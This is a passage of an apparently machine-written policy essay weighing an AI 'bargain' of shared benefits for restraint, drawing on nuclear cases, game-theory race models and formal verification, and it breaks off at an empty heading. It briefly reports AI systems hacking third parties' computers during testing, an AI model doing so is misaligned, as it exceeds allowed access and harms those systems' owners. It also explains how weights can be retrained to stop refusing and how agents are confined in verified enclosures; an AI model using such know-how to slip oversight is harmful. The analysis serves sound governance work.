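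Park ended the negotiations with France in January 1976. In May, Donald Rumsfeld, the US defence secretary, told his South Korean counterpart that Washington would review the whole relationship if Seoul insisted on a bomb. Park suspended the weapons programme in December, twenty months after South Korea ratified the treaty.

The records don't show how much each threat contributed. According to the Nautilus Institute, the CIA thought Park gave up the French plant to avoid friction in the alliance. This is plausible because if building a bomb had driven the Americans away, South Korea would have been left facing the danger the bomb was meant to address. The threat to the reactors was smaller but easier to believe, because the United States could refuse a loan with little harm to itself, whereas abandoning South Korea would have damaged its own position in Asia. The threat to the reactors alone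 probably would not have stopped a president who feared for his country's survival, but it may have helped persuade him that the Americans were serious.

Historians also disagree about how badly Park wanted the bomb. The Nautilus Institute's analysts think he sought it mostly for political and symbolic reasons, while APLN emphasises the threat from North Korea. If Park was mainly bargaining for American attention, stopping him was less of an achievement than it appears.

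The settlement also had to be maintained. Some weapons-related work continued after December 1976, and South Korean officials hinted again that the country might build nuclear weapons when President Carter announced a larger troop withdrawal in 1977. In 2004 the South Korean government admitted that its scientists had secretly separated a little plutonium in 1982 and enriched a little uranium in 2000. But the country never built a weapon, and its civilian nuclear industry grew into one of the world's largest.

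### Iran's claim to enrichment

Iran has belonged to the NPT since the outset. The United States gave it a research reactor in the 1960s, and the shah planned a large nuclear power programme. After the 1979 revolution, Western suppliers pulled out. A West German company left two reactors at Bushehr unfinished, and Iran could not get enriched uranium from a French-based venture in which it had invested. Iranian officials have often cited this experience as a reason to make their own fuel. A supplier that cuts off a customer loses its leverage and gives the customer a reason to become independent.

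Iran bought centrifuge technology from the black-market network of A. Q. Khan, a leading figure in Pakistan's bomb programme. It secretly built an enrichment plant at Natanz, which an Iranian opposition group exposed in 2002. The IAEA later concluded that Iran had done coordinated work relevant to developing a nuclear explosive until the end of 2003. Iranian leaders have always denied wanting a bomb.

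Meanwhile, Russia finished one of the Bushehr reactors. Russia supplies the fuel and takes it back once it is spent, so Iran has no need to enrich uranium for the reactor and is left with little plutonium to extract.

Iran says the treaty's right to peaceful nuclear energy includes enrichment, and points out that other non-nuclear-weapon states, including Japan and Brazil, have enrichment plants. Its opponents reply that the right depends on obeying the ban on weapons and accepting safeguards, and that Iran hid its plants from inspectors. They also point out that from 2006 the UN Security Council ordered Iran to suspend enrichment.

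In 2015 Iran and six world powers agreed on a compromise. Iran could keep enriching some uranium, but only to a low level, and it had to remove about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges, give up nearly all its enriched uranium and accept unusually close inspection. In return, it received relief from sanctions. Many of the limits were due to expire after ten to fifteen years, which was one of the critics' main objections.

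IAEA inspectors reported that Iran observed the agreement's limits for more than three years after they took effect in January 2016. President Trump withdrew the United States in 2018 and restored American sanctions, and from July 2019 Iran exceeded the limits in stages. Supporters of the agreement blame its collapse on the American withdrawal, while opponents think that Iran was only waiting for the restrictions to expire. The agreement did not last long enough to settle that dispute, but it does show that Iran would accept strict limits for a time. Trade and oil revenue were a much bigger part of what Iran received in return than nuclear technology was.

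On 12 June 2025 Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. The IAEA arranged to inspect it on 13 June, but Israel started bombing Iran that day, and the United States later joined in. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants that inspectors knew to be operating. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency has still not seen the Isfahan plant and does not know exactly where it is or whether it contains nuclear material.

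Bombing also left inspectors knowing much less about Iran's nuclear program. Murphy (2026) writes in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that Tehran has never explained what became of its highly enriched uranium, some of it close to weapons grade. In the quarter before the IAEA's board met in November 2026, inspectors visited only the undamaged reactor at Bushehr.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. A ceasefire took effect in April (AFP, *Iran insists on nuclear enrichment under any deal with US*), but the two sides have not reached a settlement. In September a senior Iranian official said that Iran would make no concessions on its nuclear programme even if Washington accepted Iran's terms for reopening the Strait of Hormuz (Hafezi and Durfee 2026, *Iran will make no nuclear concessions, Iranian official says*).

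By early December fighting over the American blockade of Iran's oil exports had intensified. The Jerusalem Post's *Guterres says Iran-US war can end if Hormuz reopens* reports that on 5 December the UN secretary-general proposed that Iran reopen the strait and the United States accept Iranian enrichment under inspection. The NPT sets no limit on civilian enrichment, though Guterres thought it set one of 3.75 per cent. The 2015 agreement did set a limit, of 3.67 per cent. On 6 December Iran's mission in Vienna also said that the treaty contains no limit, according to Iranian state-run Press TV's *Iran mission rejects arbitrary caps on ‘inalienable’ right to enrichment* (2026). The United States still wants Iran to stop enriching and send its stockpile abroad, but Iran has refused, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*.

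Iran remains in the NPT for now. In November it said that it had not suspended its commitments, according to the Dominican Republic Post's *Iran backs nuclear treaty even as hardliners raise prospect of bomb* (2026). But parliament is considering a bill to withdraw, and Abbas Araghchi, the foreign minister, says that the treaty failed to protect the country. He omits Iran's own concealment. Still, other governments may notice that accepting inspection did not protect Iran's declared sites from attack. A state that disclosed its data centres under an AI agreement would have a similar worry, particularly if the other parties had reserved the right to bomb them.

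### Reactors without enrichment in the Emirates

In its 2009 nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States, the United Arab Emirates promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel on its territory, a restriction that Iran rejects. American law requires a cooperation agreement, known as a 123 agreement after Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act, before US companies may export reactors. If the Emirates breaks its promise, the United States may end cooperation and demand the return of what it supplied. The Emirates had already announced the restriction as its own policy, and it also banned both activities in domestic law.

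Later that year, 33 years after South Korea suspended its weapons programme, a South Korean consortium won a contract worth about $20 billion to build four power reactors at Barakah. The last reactor entered commercial operation in 2024, and the four together supply about a quarter of the Emirates' electricity.

The agreement turned the Emirates' reversible policy into a commitment with a penalty for breaking it. It probably did much less to prevent a bomb. The country had no known weapons programme and little nuclear industry, and it relied on the United States for protection. Making fuel for four reactors would also have cost more than buying it. The Emirates therefore gave up something it had little use for and gained Washington's trust, which it badly needed because Khan's network had moved centrifuge parts through Dubai.

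American officials called the terms a "gold standard" and hoped that other countries would adopt them. Taiwan accepted a similar ban in its 2014 agreement, but it too depended on American protection, and the United States had already stopped a weapons programme there. Jordan refused, Vietnam offered only a non-binding statement of intent, and Saudi Arabia held out for years.

Most governments dislike permanently giving up what they regard as a treaty right, even if they do not plan to use it. Those that refuse to do so can try other suppliers, such as Russia, which do not usually demand the same promise. Saudi Arabia was especially reluctant to accept a limit that Iran had rejected.

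The United States also weakened its case by treating some countries more generously. Its 2008 agreement with India allowed for reprocessing, although India had tested nuclear weapons and never joined the NPT. In November 2025 the United States said it supported a process leading to civilian enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea. The Emirates had anticipated this problem within the Middle East, and a document attached to their agreement lets them ask for new terms if the United States gives another non-nuclear-weapon state in the region a better deal.

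### When the offer seems to have helped

Offering peaceful technology seems to have worked best when the offer excluded the sensitive steps, when the supplier could cut it off and when restraint also served the recipient's security. Excluding the sensitive steps made the most difference to what a country could do with the help. India could use help meant for research to build a bomb because it controlled the spent fuel. Russia, by contrast, has kept control of the fuel at Bushehr through years of crisis over the rest of Iran's programme.

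Cutting off supply is more useful as a threat than as a punishment. South Korea changed course while it still had reactors and loans to lose. Canada cut off supplies to India only after the nuclear test, and the Soviet Union reduced the effect. In Iran, the loss of foreign supplies strengthened the argument for self-sufficiency. The threat therefore has to be clear in advance, the other suppliers have to support it, and the recipient has to believe that the benefits will continue if it complies.

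These are only four cases, chosen because they are instructive and well known, so they cannot establish how often such bargains succeed. Other cases might have suggested a different lesson. Japan, for example, enriches uranium and reprocesses spent fuel but has never built a bomb, so preventing a bomb does not always require excluding those steps.

The favourable conditions also tended to occur together. South Korea and the Emirates relied on the United States for both nuclear technology and protection, so their histories cannot show whether the technology would have been enough without the protection. Robichaud thinks that security guarantees, export controls and the threat of punishment reinforced one another, and that a general norm against acquiring nuclear weapons may have mattered even more.

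The two successes are most relevant to countries that would buy advanced AI from an ally and could not soon build it themselves. Such a country might well give up unverified general agents in return for reliable access to verified AI, especially if its neighbours did the same. China, by contrast, has its own AI industry and no American protection to lose. If it accepted restraint at all, its main reason would probably have to be that the United States did too.

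## What game theory says about sharing technology for restraint

South Korea and the Emirates made their deals with a protector that could punish them. The United States and China have no such protector, so a bargain between them would last only as long as each preferred keeping it to breaking it. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can test whether sharing technology would give both sides that preference. In a preliminary 2022 draft, Stafford and Trager, who regard the NPT as a successful trade of this kind, set out the model closest to the AI bargain.

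### A race in which the leader can share

Two states develop AI over many periods. The leader has made A₁ discoveries and the laggard A₂, so the gap between them is G = A₁ − A₂. Transformative AI is a breakthrough so powerful that the race ends when one state reaches it. Neither state knows how many discoveries away it is.

Every period follows the same order. The numbers in brackets come from Stafford and Trager's main example.

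1. Each state chooses whether to do research, which costs 1.
2. A state that does research makes a discovery with probability ν (0.4). With probability ϕ it also causes a failure, such as an accident, which costs both states λ. The example needs only the expected loss, λϕ (0.25).
3. A discovery that goes beyond what either state already knew has a probability θ (0.1) of being transformative AI. If it is, the winner gains τ (1) in every later period and the loser pays κ (4).
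4. If the race continues, the state that is ahead can hand over some or all of its extra discoveries. The recipient can use them without risk of failure, because the leader has already tested them.

Each discovery is worth α (0.9) per period. A state that has it alone gets the full amount, while two states that both have it get half each. A benefit next period counts for δ (0.95) times as much as the same benefit now.

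Under the pact, the laggard does no research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it shares an older discovery with the laggard, which keeps the gap constant. The leader does not share once it reaches transformative AI. If the laggard does any research, or the leader fails to share, both return to racing permanently.

In the example, the laggard saves 1.25 per period by stopping, because it avoids both the cost of research and the expected loss from its own failures. Its knowledge still grows about as fast as if it had kept working. But it gives up any chance of winning, and after 25 periods on average it starts losing 4 per period forever. The leader is certain to win and faces fewer failures, but it loses half the benefit from every discovery it hands over.

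### Why the gap can be too small or too large

Stafford and Trager found that the pact works in this example only at a gap of two. The figures below come from solving their model, with the cost of one period's research as the unit. A plus sign means the state does better by keeping the pact.

| Gap | Laggard's chance of winning a race | Laggard's gain from the pact | Leader's gain from the pact | Result |
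|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 per cent | −4.1 | +3.3 | The laggard races |
| 2 | 24 per cent | +2.2 | +0.8 | Both keep the pact |
| 3 | 17 per cent | +5.8 | −0.5 | The leader stops sharing |

A laggard one discovery behind would win more than a third of races, and winning is worth 5 more per period than losing, forever. A saving of 1.25 is too little for it to give up that chance. If it is two discoveries behind, its chance of winning drops to about a quarter, and the same saving is enough.

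The leader, by contrast, has more reason to break the pact as the gap widens. If the laggard had no hope of catching up, the leader would gain about 2.3 by breaking the pact, mainly because it would keep its new knowledge to itself. But breaking the pact also lets the laggard try to overtake it. That risk lowers the leader's payoff by 5.5 at a gap of one and 3.1 at a gap of two, but by only 1.7 at a gap of three, which is less than the gain from breaking the pact.

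If losing the race lowers the loser's payoff by only 1 per period instead of 4, no deal is possible at any gap. The laggard would accept the pact even when it was just one discovery behind. But the risk of being overtaken lowers the leader's payoff by only about 1.0 at that gap, and by less at larger ones, so the leader always prefers to keep its discoveries. Higher stakes can therefore make a deal possible, because the leader has more to lose if it is overtaken.

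Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. It appears when discoveries come quickly, each one is unlikely to be the last step, the stakes are high and ordinary AI is moderately valuable. If ordinary AI is worth too little, a laggard that is far behind drops out without being offered anything. If it is worth too much, both sides want to keep researching, whatever the gap between them. Supporters of the AI bargain may therefore not expect that very useful AI, though an attractive reward for restraint, is also harder to trade, because sharing it means giving up a lot and developing it alone is tempting.

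Fear of accidents can remove the upper limit on the gap, so that the leader keeps sharing however far ahead it is. In the example, this would happen if the expected loss from each state's research rose from 0.25 to more than 0.45 per period, the amount the leader gains each period from keeping one discovery to itself. A government that seriously feared a rival's unverified general agent might be in this position.

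Negotiators could not use the model to decide whether today's gap is suitable. Scher and colleagues estimated that the nearest Chinese company was about six months behind, but nobody knows how many of the model's discoveries equal a six-month lead. Also, only one gap works in the example, although other values give a wider range.

There is a similar pattern in nuclear history. According to a chapter published by the Carnegie Endowment in 2018, a state can extract the most from the United States when it first becomes able to produce fissile material. Before then, its threat to build a bomb is weak, and afterwards each further step makes its promise to stop harder to believe. The danger of being too advanced is slightly different from the one Stafford and Trager describe, because here the other side doubts the state's promise, whereas their laggard prefers to race.

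Stafford and Trager also see the Goldilocks effect in the NPT, because some countries were close enough to a bomb to worry the superpowers and most were far enough away to accept reactors instead. The second point is plausible, but the first doesn't fit their model well. The leader in their model shares technology because it might lose the race, and by 1968 the United States had already had the bomb for 23 years. The United States feared what would happen if more countries had bombs, which is closer to the model's shared losses from failures than to its prize for coming first.

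### Pacts in which one side can hide its work

In the basic model each state sees everything the other does. Stafford and Trager relaxed this in two extensions and solved both by computer.

In the first, the laggard can do research secretly while still receiving the leader's discoveries. Using its own findings extensively would expose it, and so would a failure. For some parameter values the laggard would gain by cheating, so the leader refuses to share. For others the laggard stays honest without any inspection, particularly when transformative AI is many periods away or when failures are likely or severe. In those cases its chance of winning is too small to justify secret research.

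In the second extension, the laggard cannot see whether the leader has discovered anding, so the leader can't promise to share after each discovery. Instead, it shares one discovery every K periods. This can also work, but a run of bad luck may leave the leader with nothing to share that the laggard does not already know. The pact then collapses because the laggard cannot tell bad luck from cheating.

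In each extension, only one side lacks information about the other, but two rivals with secret laboratories could both lack it. Stafford and Trager also accept that real agreements will often need some way to detect large-scale cheating.

### Why payments can unravel when shared knowledge does not

A leader that wants to keep its knowledge to itself might prefer to pay the laggard to stop. A single large payment fails because the laggard can take the money and race anyway. Regular payments look safer, but they let the gap grow, because the leader keeps making discoveries while the laggard is idle.

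Suppose, for illustration, that the laggard would stop racing without payment once it was ten discoveries behind. The leader would then stop paying at ten. At nine, the laggard would see that payments were about to end and start racing while it still had a chance. The leader would expect this and stop paying at eight. The same reasoning applies at each earlier step, so neither side agrees to the deal.

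Sharing knowledge avoids this because it keeps the gap between the leader and the laggard constant. If the leader reneges after ten years, the laggard is no further behind than on the first day and can resume racing, which gives the leader a reason to keep sharing. The leader also shares its discoveries one at a time, so it always has something left to withhold if the laggard cheats.

Payments can work when discoveries are rare, because the laggard may expect them to continue for so long that their eventual end hardly matters. For some parameter values, payments work where sharing doesn't. Sharing has the advantage when ordinary discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is still far off. That described AI fairly well when Stafford and Trager wrote, but it becomes less accurate as powerful systems get closer.

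This is a serious problem for an AI bargain that supplies only outputs or remote access. A country that receives vaccine designs, or sends questions to a model on the supplier's computers, learns little about building a general agent. That makes the help safer to give, but the recipient's ability to build advanced AI stays the same while the supplier's improves.

In the example, a pact that began at a gap of two would reach a gap of three with the leader's first discovery, after two and a half periods on average. At that gap, the leader already does better by withholding. This is only a rough guide to remote access, which Stafford and Trager mention in a footnote but do not model. Still, it indicates that the dependence that discourages the recipient from cheating also makes it easier for the supplier to stop sharing.

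A recipient could protect itself by halting its programme without dismantling it, as Justen suggests, or by insisting on some older technical knowledge along with the access. Either would make the supplier's promise more believable but also make the recipient more dangerous. Unless the supplier can bind itself in some other way, no version of the bargain can fully secure both a believable promise and a less dangerous recipient.

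### How a leader might bind itself

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convincingly make a related promise, not to use a decisive strategic advantage to threaten other countries' survival. They assume that the United States might gain such an advantage, meaning enough power to get its way on everything that matters and to keep that position indefinitely. A rival that expected this might start a war to prevent it. Restraint in their sense is compatible with building the most powerful AI, unlike the restraint in the AI bargain.

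They identify two reasons for a rival to doubt the promise. Powerful AI may transform a country's economy so much that a penalty that looks enormous now, such as a large fine, becomes trivial. Intentions also change, because governments lose elections and leaders may behave differently once they have overwhelming power.

Some costly gestures are useless in this situation. Spending a fortune would not prove the United States' good intentions, because an aggressive U.S. government would be just as willing to spend it and would have even more to gain from being left alone until its AI was ready. Once spent, the money would not affect what the government did later.

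A penalty for breaking the promise is better because it applies only to a government that attacks. In Patell and Guest's simplest model, the promise is credible only if an aggressive government would lose at least as much by breaking its word (m) as it would gain from domination (V_D). Damage to a country's reputation is probably too small a penalty, since a country that dominates the world may not care what others think of it.

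One way to raise m is to use an escrow, a forfeitable deposit like the one Justen also suggests. Patell and Guest propose using chips as the deposit. The United States could house many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked. The data centres that the AI 2040 scenario puts in Canada and Mongolia serve a similar purpose. Unlike money, chips could stay in escrow indefinitely and still be used. But nobody knows how many would be enough, and a country with a decisive advantage might be able to take them back by force.

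A more ambitious approach would remove the option of attacking. For example, American AI systems might refuse to help with an attack, or weapons might be unable to fire until an enemy had struck. Developers can't yet make a system refuse reliably. Even if they could, the system would also have to refuse to help build a successor without the same limits, and its harmless-looking inventions might still be useful in an attack.

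Patell and Guest conclude that a convincing promise would be very difficult to make if the rival were sure that the United States would gain the advantage and wanted to abuse it. They think real governments are much less sure, so partial reassurance could be enough to prevent a war. This is reasonable for preventing war, since attacking the United States would be extremely dangerous. The argument is weaker for an AI bargain, because a doubtful rival can continue its own research without attacking anyone.

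Still, a believable promise would help Stafford and Trager's pact. When losing became less harmful for both states, the pact failed because the leader stopped worrying about defeat. If the leader's promise reduced the harm of losing from 4 to 1 for the laggard alone, the pact in the example would work at a gap of one as well as two. An escrow might also secure the supply of benefits. If a supplier kept some of its chips on the recipient's territory, the recipient could seize them when the supplier cut off access and use them to resume its own development, though it might also seize them unprovoked.

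### A ban that includes the leader

In Stafford and Trager's pact, the leader still builds transformative AI. The laggard agrees to lose the race slowly and on better terms, and the sharing ends when the laggard is weakest. Justen's offer to America's rivals has much the same form, but MIRI's draft and Dalrymple's 2024 plan would also restrain the leaders.

The model also assumes that the winner can control what it has built, since τ is positive. But people who want an AI bargain mostly fear that an unverified general agent would harm its owner too, so there may be no prize for winning. Stafford and Trager acknowledge the limit of their approach and suggest that a total ban on research may be better for the most dangerous technologies.

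*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models such a ban. Two states each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. In the model, racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, a figure based loosely on surveys of AI researchers, and pausing carries none. The result depends mainly on C, the harm from losing control of AI relative to the benefit of winning safely, and W, the winner's advantage over the loser.

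When C is high enough, each state prefers to pause whatever the other does, and neither needs to be offered anything in return. When C is low, both race. In between, under some conditions, both would pause if each trusted the other to do so. Under others, which Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion", the leader pauses out of fear while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake.

An offer of benefits seems most useful in the case of subversion, but it has to go to the laggard and be worth more to it than its chance of winning. A credible promise to share the gains from AI might also help by reducing W, since Roussel and colleagues find that a smaller W makes a pause easier to sustain. Their model is too simple to show whether a ban would last, because each state makes a single choice and cannot cheat later.

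In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) allow for changes over time. They wrote after Dario Amodei of Anthropic called in September 2026 for "pacing the frontier", or slowing AI so that safety research can catch up. Their players are two profit-seeking firms that can speed up, slow down or stop at any moment, though they think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Safety research advances at a steady rate. When the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms face the risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good.

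In this model, the leader may stop even though no one shares technology or pays anyone. It races to a chosen distance beyond what is safe, then waits until either safety research or its rival catches up. Pausing permanently is not stable if the risk is low, so the firms race, while only mutual pacing is stable if the risk is high. At intermediate levels either can happen, depending on what each firm expects of the other, so an agreement might help just by changing those expectations. Faster safety research also favours pacing, so work on verification could make restraint easier even if nobody traded the results.

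Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing becomes harder to sustain if a firm can hide new capabilities until it releases them, because it can build a larger lead before its rival responds. In Stafford and Trager's model, the laggard has less reason to care about hidden progress because it has already conceded the race. A ban on everyone would thus require more openness from the leader than a deal that lets the leader win.

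Openness carries some risk. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that states compete less if they learn they are far apart, but cut safety drastically if they learn they are close. On balance, public information makes the race in their model safer than private information does, except when a small lead is very likely to decide the winner.

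### Two great powers against the rest

All these models have two players, but a treaty between an AI leader and its nearest rival would be of little use if a third country built the forbidden system. In their 2015 article *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman use a game-theoretic model and archival evidence to suggest how the nuclear treaty handled this problem.

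Coe and Vaynman argue that the NPT had to be both a grand bargain that most states joined willingly and a cartel that the superpowers forced on others, though scholars usually describe it as one or the other. Most states preferred a world with few nuclear powers and would comply if others did. A few wanted the bomb regardless, and the superpowers had to coerce them. Coercion takes a lot of effort and resources, so the superpowers could sustain it only because there were so few states to coerce. The willing states could accept restraint more easily because they expected the superpowers to stop their neighbours from getting the bomb.

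In *Article Review Forum 68*, a collection of reviews of this and related work, Maddux and Macdonald (2017) explain why the two superpowers had to act together. They shared the cost, and each needed to know that the other would not exploit its efforts. If Washington punished a friendly state for seeking a bomb while Moscow helped its own friends get one, Washington would lose influence and gain nothing. Coe and Vaynman call the arrangement collusion because the superpowers agreed on it privately, sometimes disguised it, and made other states bear the cost.

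According to Coe and Vaynman, the superpowers came round to this after seeing how difficult their own allies became once they had nuclear weapons. The historian Leopoldo Nuti disagrees in the same collection. He thinks the Soviet Union cared far more about keeping the bomb from West Germany, and that both superpowers wanted stability once each could destroy the other. He also shows that the collusion was inconsistent. Moscow did not criticise India's test in 1974, partly because a nuclear India might help balance China, and Washington set aside its objections to Pakistan's programme after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

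This account supports offering benefits as part of the AI bargain. The benefits would not have to persuade every country, as long as they persuaded enough that the United States and China had only a few left to coerce. The MIRI draft, which puts those two in charge and keeps chips from outsiders, is close to what Coe and Vaynman describe.

But the superpowers colluded to protect something they both already had. The United States and China are still competing for the most advanced AI, and would have to restrain themselves before they could police anyone else. Macdonald asks whether a rising China would want to enforce nonproliferation with the United States, as the Soviet Union did. For AI, the answer probably depends on whether Beijing expects the arrangement to keep it permanently behind the United States.

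## Whether safe AI can be separated from dangerous AI

Before the United States and China could police an AI bargain, they would have to agree on what it forbids. Nuclear negotiators could use a measurable quantity, the share of uranium-235 in a uranium sample, which is a good guide to what the uranium is for. AI has no equivalent measure, although the nuclear one is less reassuring than it looks.

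### How close reactor fuel is to a bomb

Enriching uranium means removing atoms that aren't uranium-235. Making reactor fuel, which is 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, already removes most of the atoms that must be removed to reach the 90 per cent typical of weapons. About seven in every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium are uranium-235. Reaching 5 per cent means removing some 860 of the others, and going from there to 90 per cent means removing only about 130 more.

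A real plant also loses some uranium-235 in its waste, so physicists use a more exact measure of effort, the separative work unit. Holdren calculates in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* that producing a kilogram of 93 per cent uranium takes about 202 units if the plant starts with natural uranium. If it starts with reactor fuel enriched to 5 per cent, it needs 19.7 kilograms of fuel and only 58 units. Making that fuel takes about 144 units, so 71 per cent of the work is done before the plant does anything unusual for a civilian programme. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's graphic *A Little Enrichment Goes a Long Way* (2019) gives 70 per cent.

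Iran had enriched uranium to 60 per cent before the 2025 strikes. Holdren estimates that reaching that level takes 97 per cent of the work needed to reach 90 per cent. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation calculates that raising Iran's stockpile from 60 to 90 per cent would add about 1 per cent to the work already done on it. Holdren's equivalent figure is nearer 3 per cent, mostly because he assumes that the plant would leave much less uranium-235 in its waste.

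About 2,900 modern centrifuges would keep one large power reactor fueled. Holdren calculates that the same centrifuges could instead enrich enough uranium for roughly 15 to 30 bombs a year, depending on the design.

The line between civilian and weapons uranium also has exceptions on both sides. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation points out that some research reactors use uranium enriched to 90 per cent to produce medical isotopes. A bomb can also be made with uranium enriched to less than that. Holdren estimates that Iran's 440 kilograms at 60 per cent would have been enough for four or five bombs without further enrichment, though the bombs would have been too heavy for a missile.

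The enrichment threshold is mainly useful as a warning. An inspector who finds uranium enriched to 20 per cent in a plant declared for 5 per cent can report it without guessing what the owner intends. But the threshold doesn't keep a country with an enrichment plant far from a weapon.

### One model as a tool and as an agent

Governments have not agreed on an AI equivalent of weapons-grade uranium. The closest equivalent is a threshold for the computation used in training. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. This is a bit like counting how long the centrifuges ran without measuring the uranium's enrichment. Training computation is a rough guide to what a model can do, and it doesn't show what anyone has connected the model to.

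That omission matters because whether a system is a general agent depends partly on how people set it up. On its own, a language model takes in text and returns text. Suppose a chemist asks one which catalysts might suit a reaction, reads the answer and goes to the laboratory. The model is a bounded tool here, because the chemist decides what happens next. To turn the same model into an agent, a programmer adds some software and permissions:

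- a loop, which gives the model a goal, asks it for the next step, carries out that step, reports the result to the model and repeats until the work is done
- tools, such as the ability to run code, search the web and send messages
- a memory, usually files in which the model keeps notes for later steps
- permissions, such as passwords, a budget and the right to act without asking anyone

Turning a model into an agent doesn't change its weights, and a programmer can write a basic agent loop in an afternoon. By contrast, a country that wants to turn reactor fuel into bomb material still needs a hall full of centrifuges.

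Running a weak model in a loop doesn't make it competent. Many people tried this with the models of 2023, and most of the resulting agents got stuck or wandered off the task. Developers now train their models to carry out long tasks, so training has become the hard part of building a general agent. Once a developer has trained such a model, though, turning it into an agent is a small step that outsiders may not be able to see.

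*AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) recalls that in one summer, systems developed by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each hacked into third parties' computers during testing, and an OpenAI system produced new mathematics with proofs that anyone could check. Anthropic's Claude models have done both kinds of work, since in October they proved security properties of widely used software. A treaty that permitted or banned "Claude" would not distinguish between these two kinds of work. The difference lies largely in what the system can access and whether anyone checks its work before it takes effect.

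### What a supplier could hand over

A supplier could deliver the benefits of AI as checked outputs, as remote access to a system it runs, or as the model itself.

Checked outputs, such as a vaccine design, a proof or the control program for a power grid, are the hardest to divert to a forbidden use. A vaccine design cannot be used to build a general agent. Article V of the NPT, which offered nuclear explosions as a service, rested on the same idea.

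An output can be correct and still dangerous. A valid proof that a common cipher is breakable would help thieves. A thorough search for software flaws produces a list that attackers would want, and Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude found bugs that had escaped detection for years. Suppliers would have to review outputs for danger as well as error. They would also have to limit the quantity of outputs, because a developer can train its own model to imitate a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation. Millions of worked solutions to programming problems would be useful for this, while a few vaccine designs would not.

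Remote access is easier to misuse because the customer chooses the questions. A customer that can exchange text with a model can build an agent around it by running the loop and tools on its own computers. The supplier then hosts the most important part of the customer's agent. It can monitor for this or restrict what customers connect to the model.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes data centres that would run trained models under an extreme version of such restrictions. The software would be fixed, the centres would have few outside connections, and hardly anyone could enter. Governments could build them today with proven technology. RAND acknowledges that the restrictions limit the centres' general use, and recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A ministry that wanted an AI system to answer letters and update its records would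 find such a centre frustrating, because those tasks need outside connections that the centre restricts.

Handing over a general model's weights removes all these controls. The recipient can privately add the loop and the permissions. It can also retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, which takes a tiny fraction of the original training.

A narrow model is much safer to give away. One trained only to predict the shapes of proteins can't plan or use language, so it would be almost no help in building a general agent, though it might help someone make a toxin. In this respect, narrow models are easier to separate from general agents than reactor fuel is from bomb material, because a country with reactor fuel has already done 71 per cent of the enrichment for a bomb.

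### What AI can now prove

Checked outputs are only useful to offer if somebody can check them. This has become far easier for software and mathematics since 2025. The checking is done by formal verification, in which a proof assistant, such as Lean or Rocq, checks every step of a proof that a program meets its specification.

Writing these proofs used to be so laborious that few people tried it on real software. Donaldson (2026), in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system. Its 8,700 lines of code needed around 165,000 lines of proof. When the team later added one feature, re-verifying the system took about a person-year.

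Language models suit formal verification because the proof checker rejects their mistakes. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, notes that the checker has been verified, so it is virtually impossible to get an invalid proof past it. Donaldson had largely moved from formal verification to software testing because verification would not scale. He thinks the models of late 2025 brought a sudden, large improvement. With their help, he completed a sizeable proof in Lean, which he had never used before.

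Larger results followed in 2026. Anthropic and the company Theorem started with tests that feed random inputs to open-source software to see whether it crashes. Claude replaced those tests with proofs that the software won't crash on any input under 64 megabytes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work covered 123 software libraries and took a few weeks.

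Later that month the security firm Zellic and its partner V12 published a proof about a whole Linux program for x86 processors, the kind in most PCs and servers. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, explains that the proof concerns the finished machine code, so nobody has to trust the compiler that produced it. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how one person using ordinary AI subscriptions built a set of verified layers in five weeks, from an application down to a chip design ready for manufacture. Expert teams had spent years on earlier projects of this type. However, that person was a specialist in formal methods, and the paper does not claim that others could do the same.

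Some of this effort is now going into the software that runs AI. Donaldson and colleagues have started Keystone, a project funded through ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, to verify the software that serves language models to customers. This software is well suited to verification because it has a clear specification. Mathematics describes exactly how a language model's next word depends on its weights and the preceding text, and a fast server should compute the same thing. The project is also concerned with keeping customers who share a processor from seeing each other's queries. Success would make remote access more trustworthy for both sides of an AI bargain, but it wouldn't show that the model's output is safe.

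*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, similarly proposes using verification to confine agents. Engineers could prove that an agent operates only within approved systems, or that limits on the data leaving a system always hold. The agenda ranks this work ninth in importance and predicts that it will secure many vulnerable components without eliminating all the risks. The agent itself would remain unverified, but verifying its enclosure is much more achievable than verifying the agent. The weak point is the output that is allowed to leave the enclosure, because a proof can show that only approved reports come out but not that officials would be wise to follow them.

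All these proofs came from general-purpose models that nobody has verified, so a country that gave up unverified agents entirely would lose its best source of new proofs. The AI bargain would have to let someone run those agents in an enclosure and release only what the checker accepts. According to the call for proposals behind Keystone, "speed from AI does not require trust in AI", which is true of a proof once the checker has accepted it.

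### Where a proof stops

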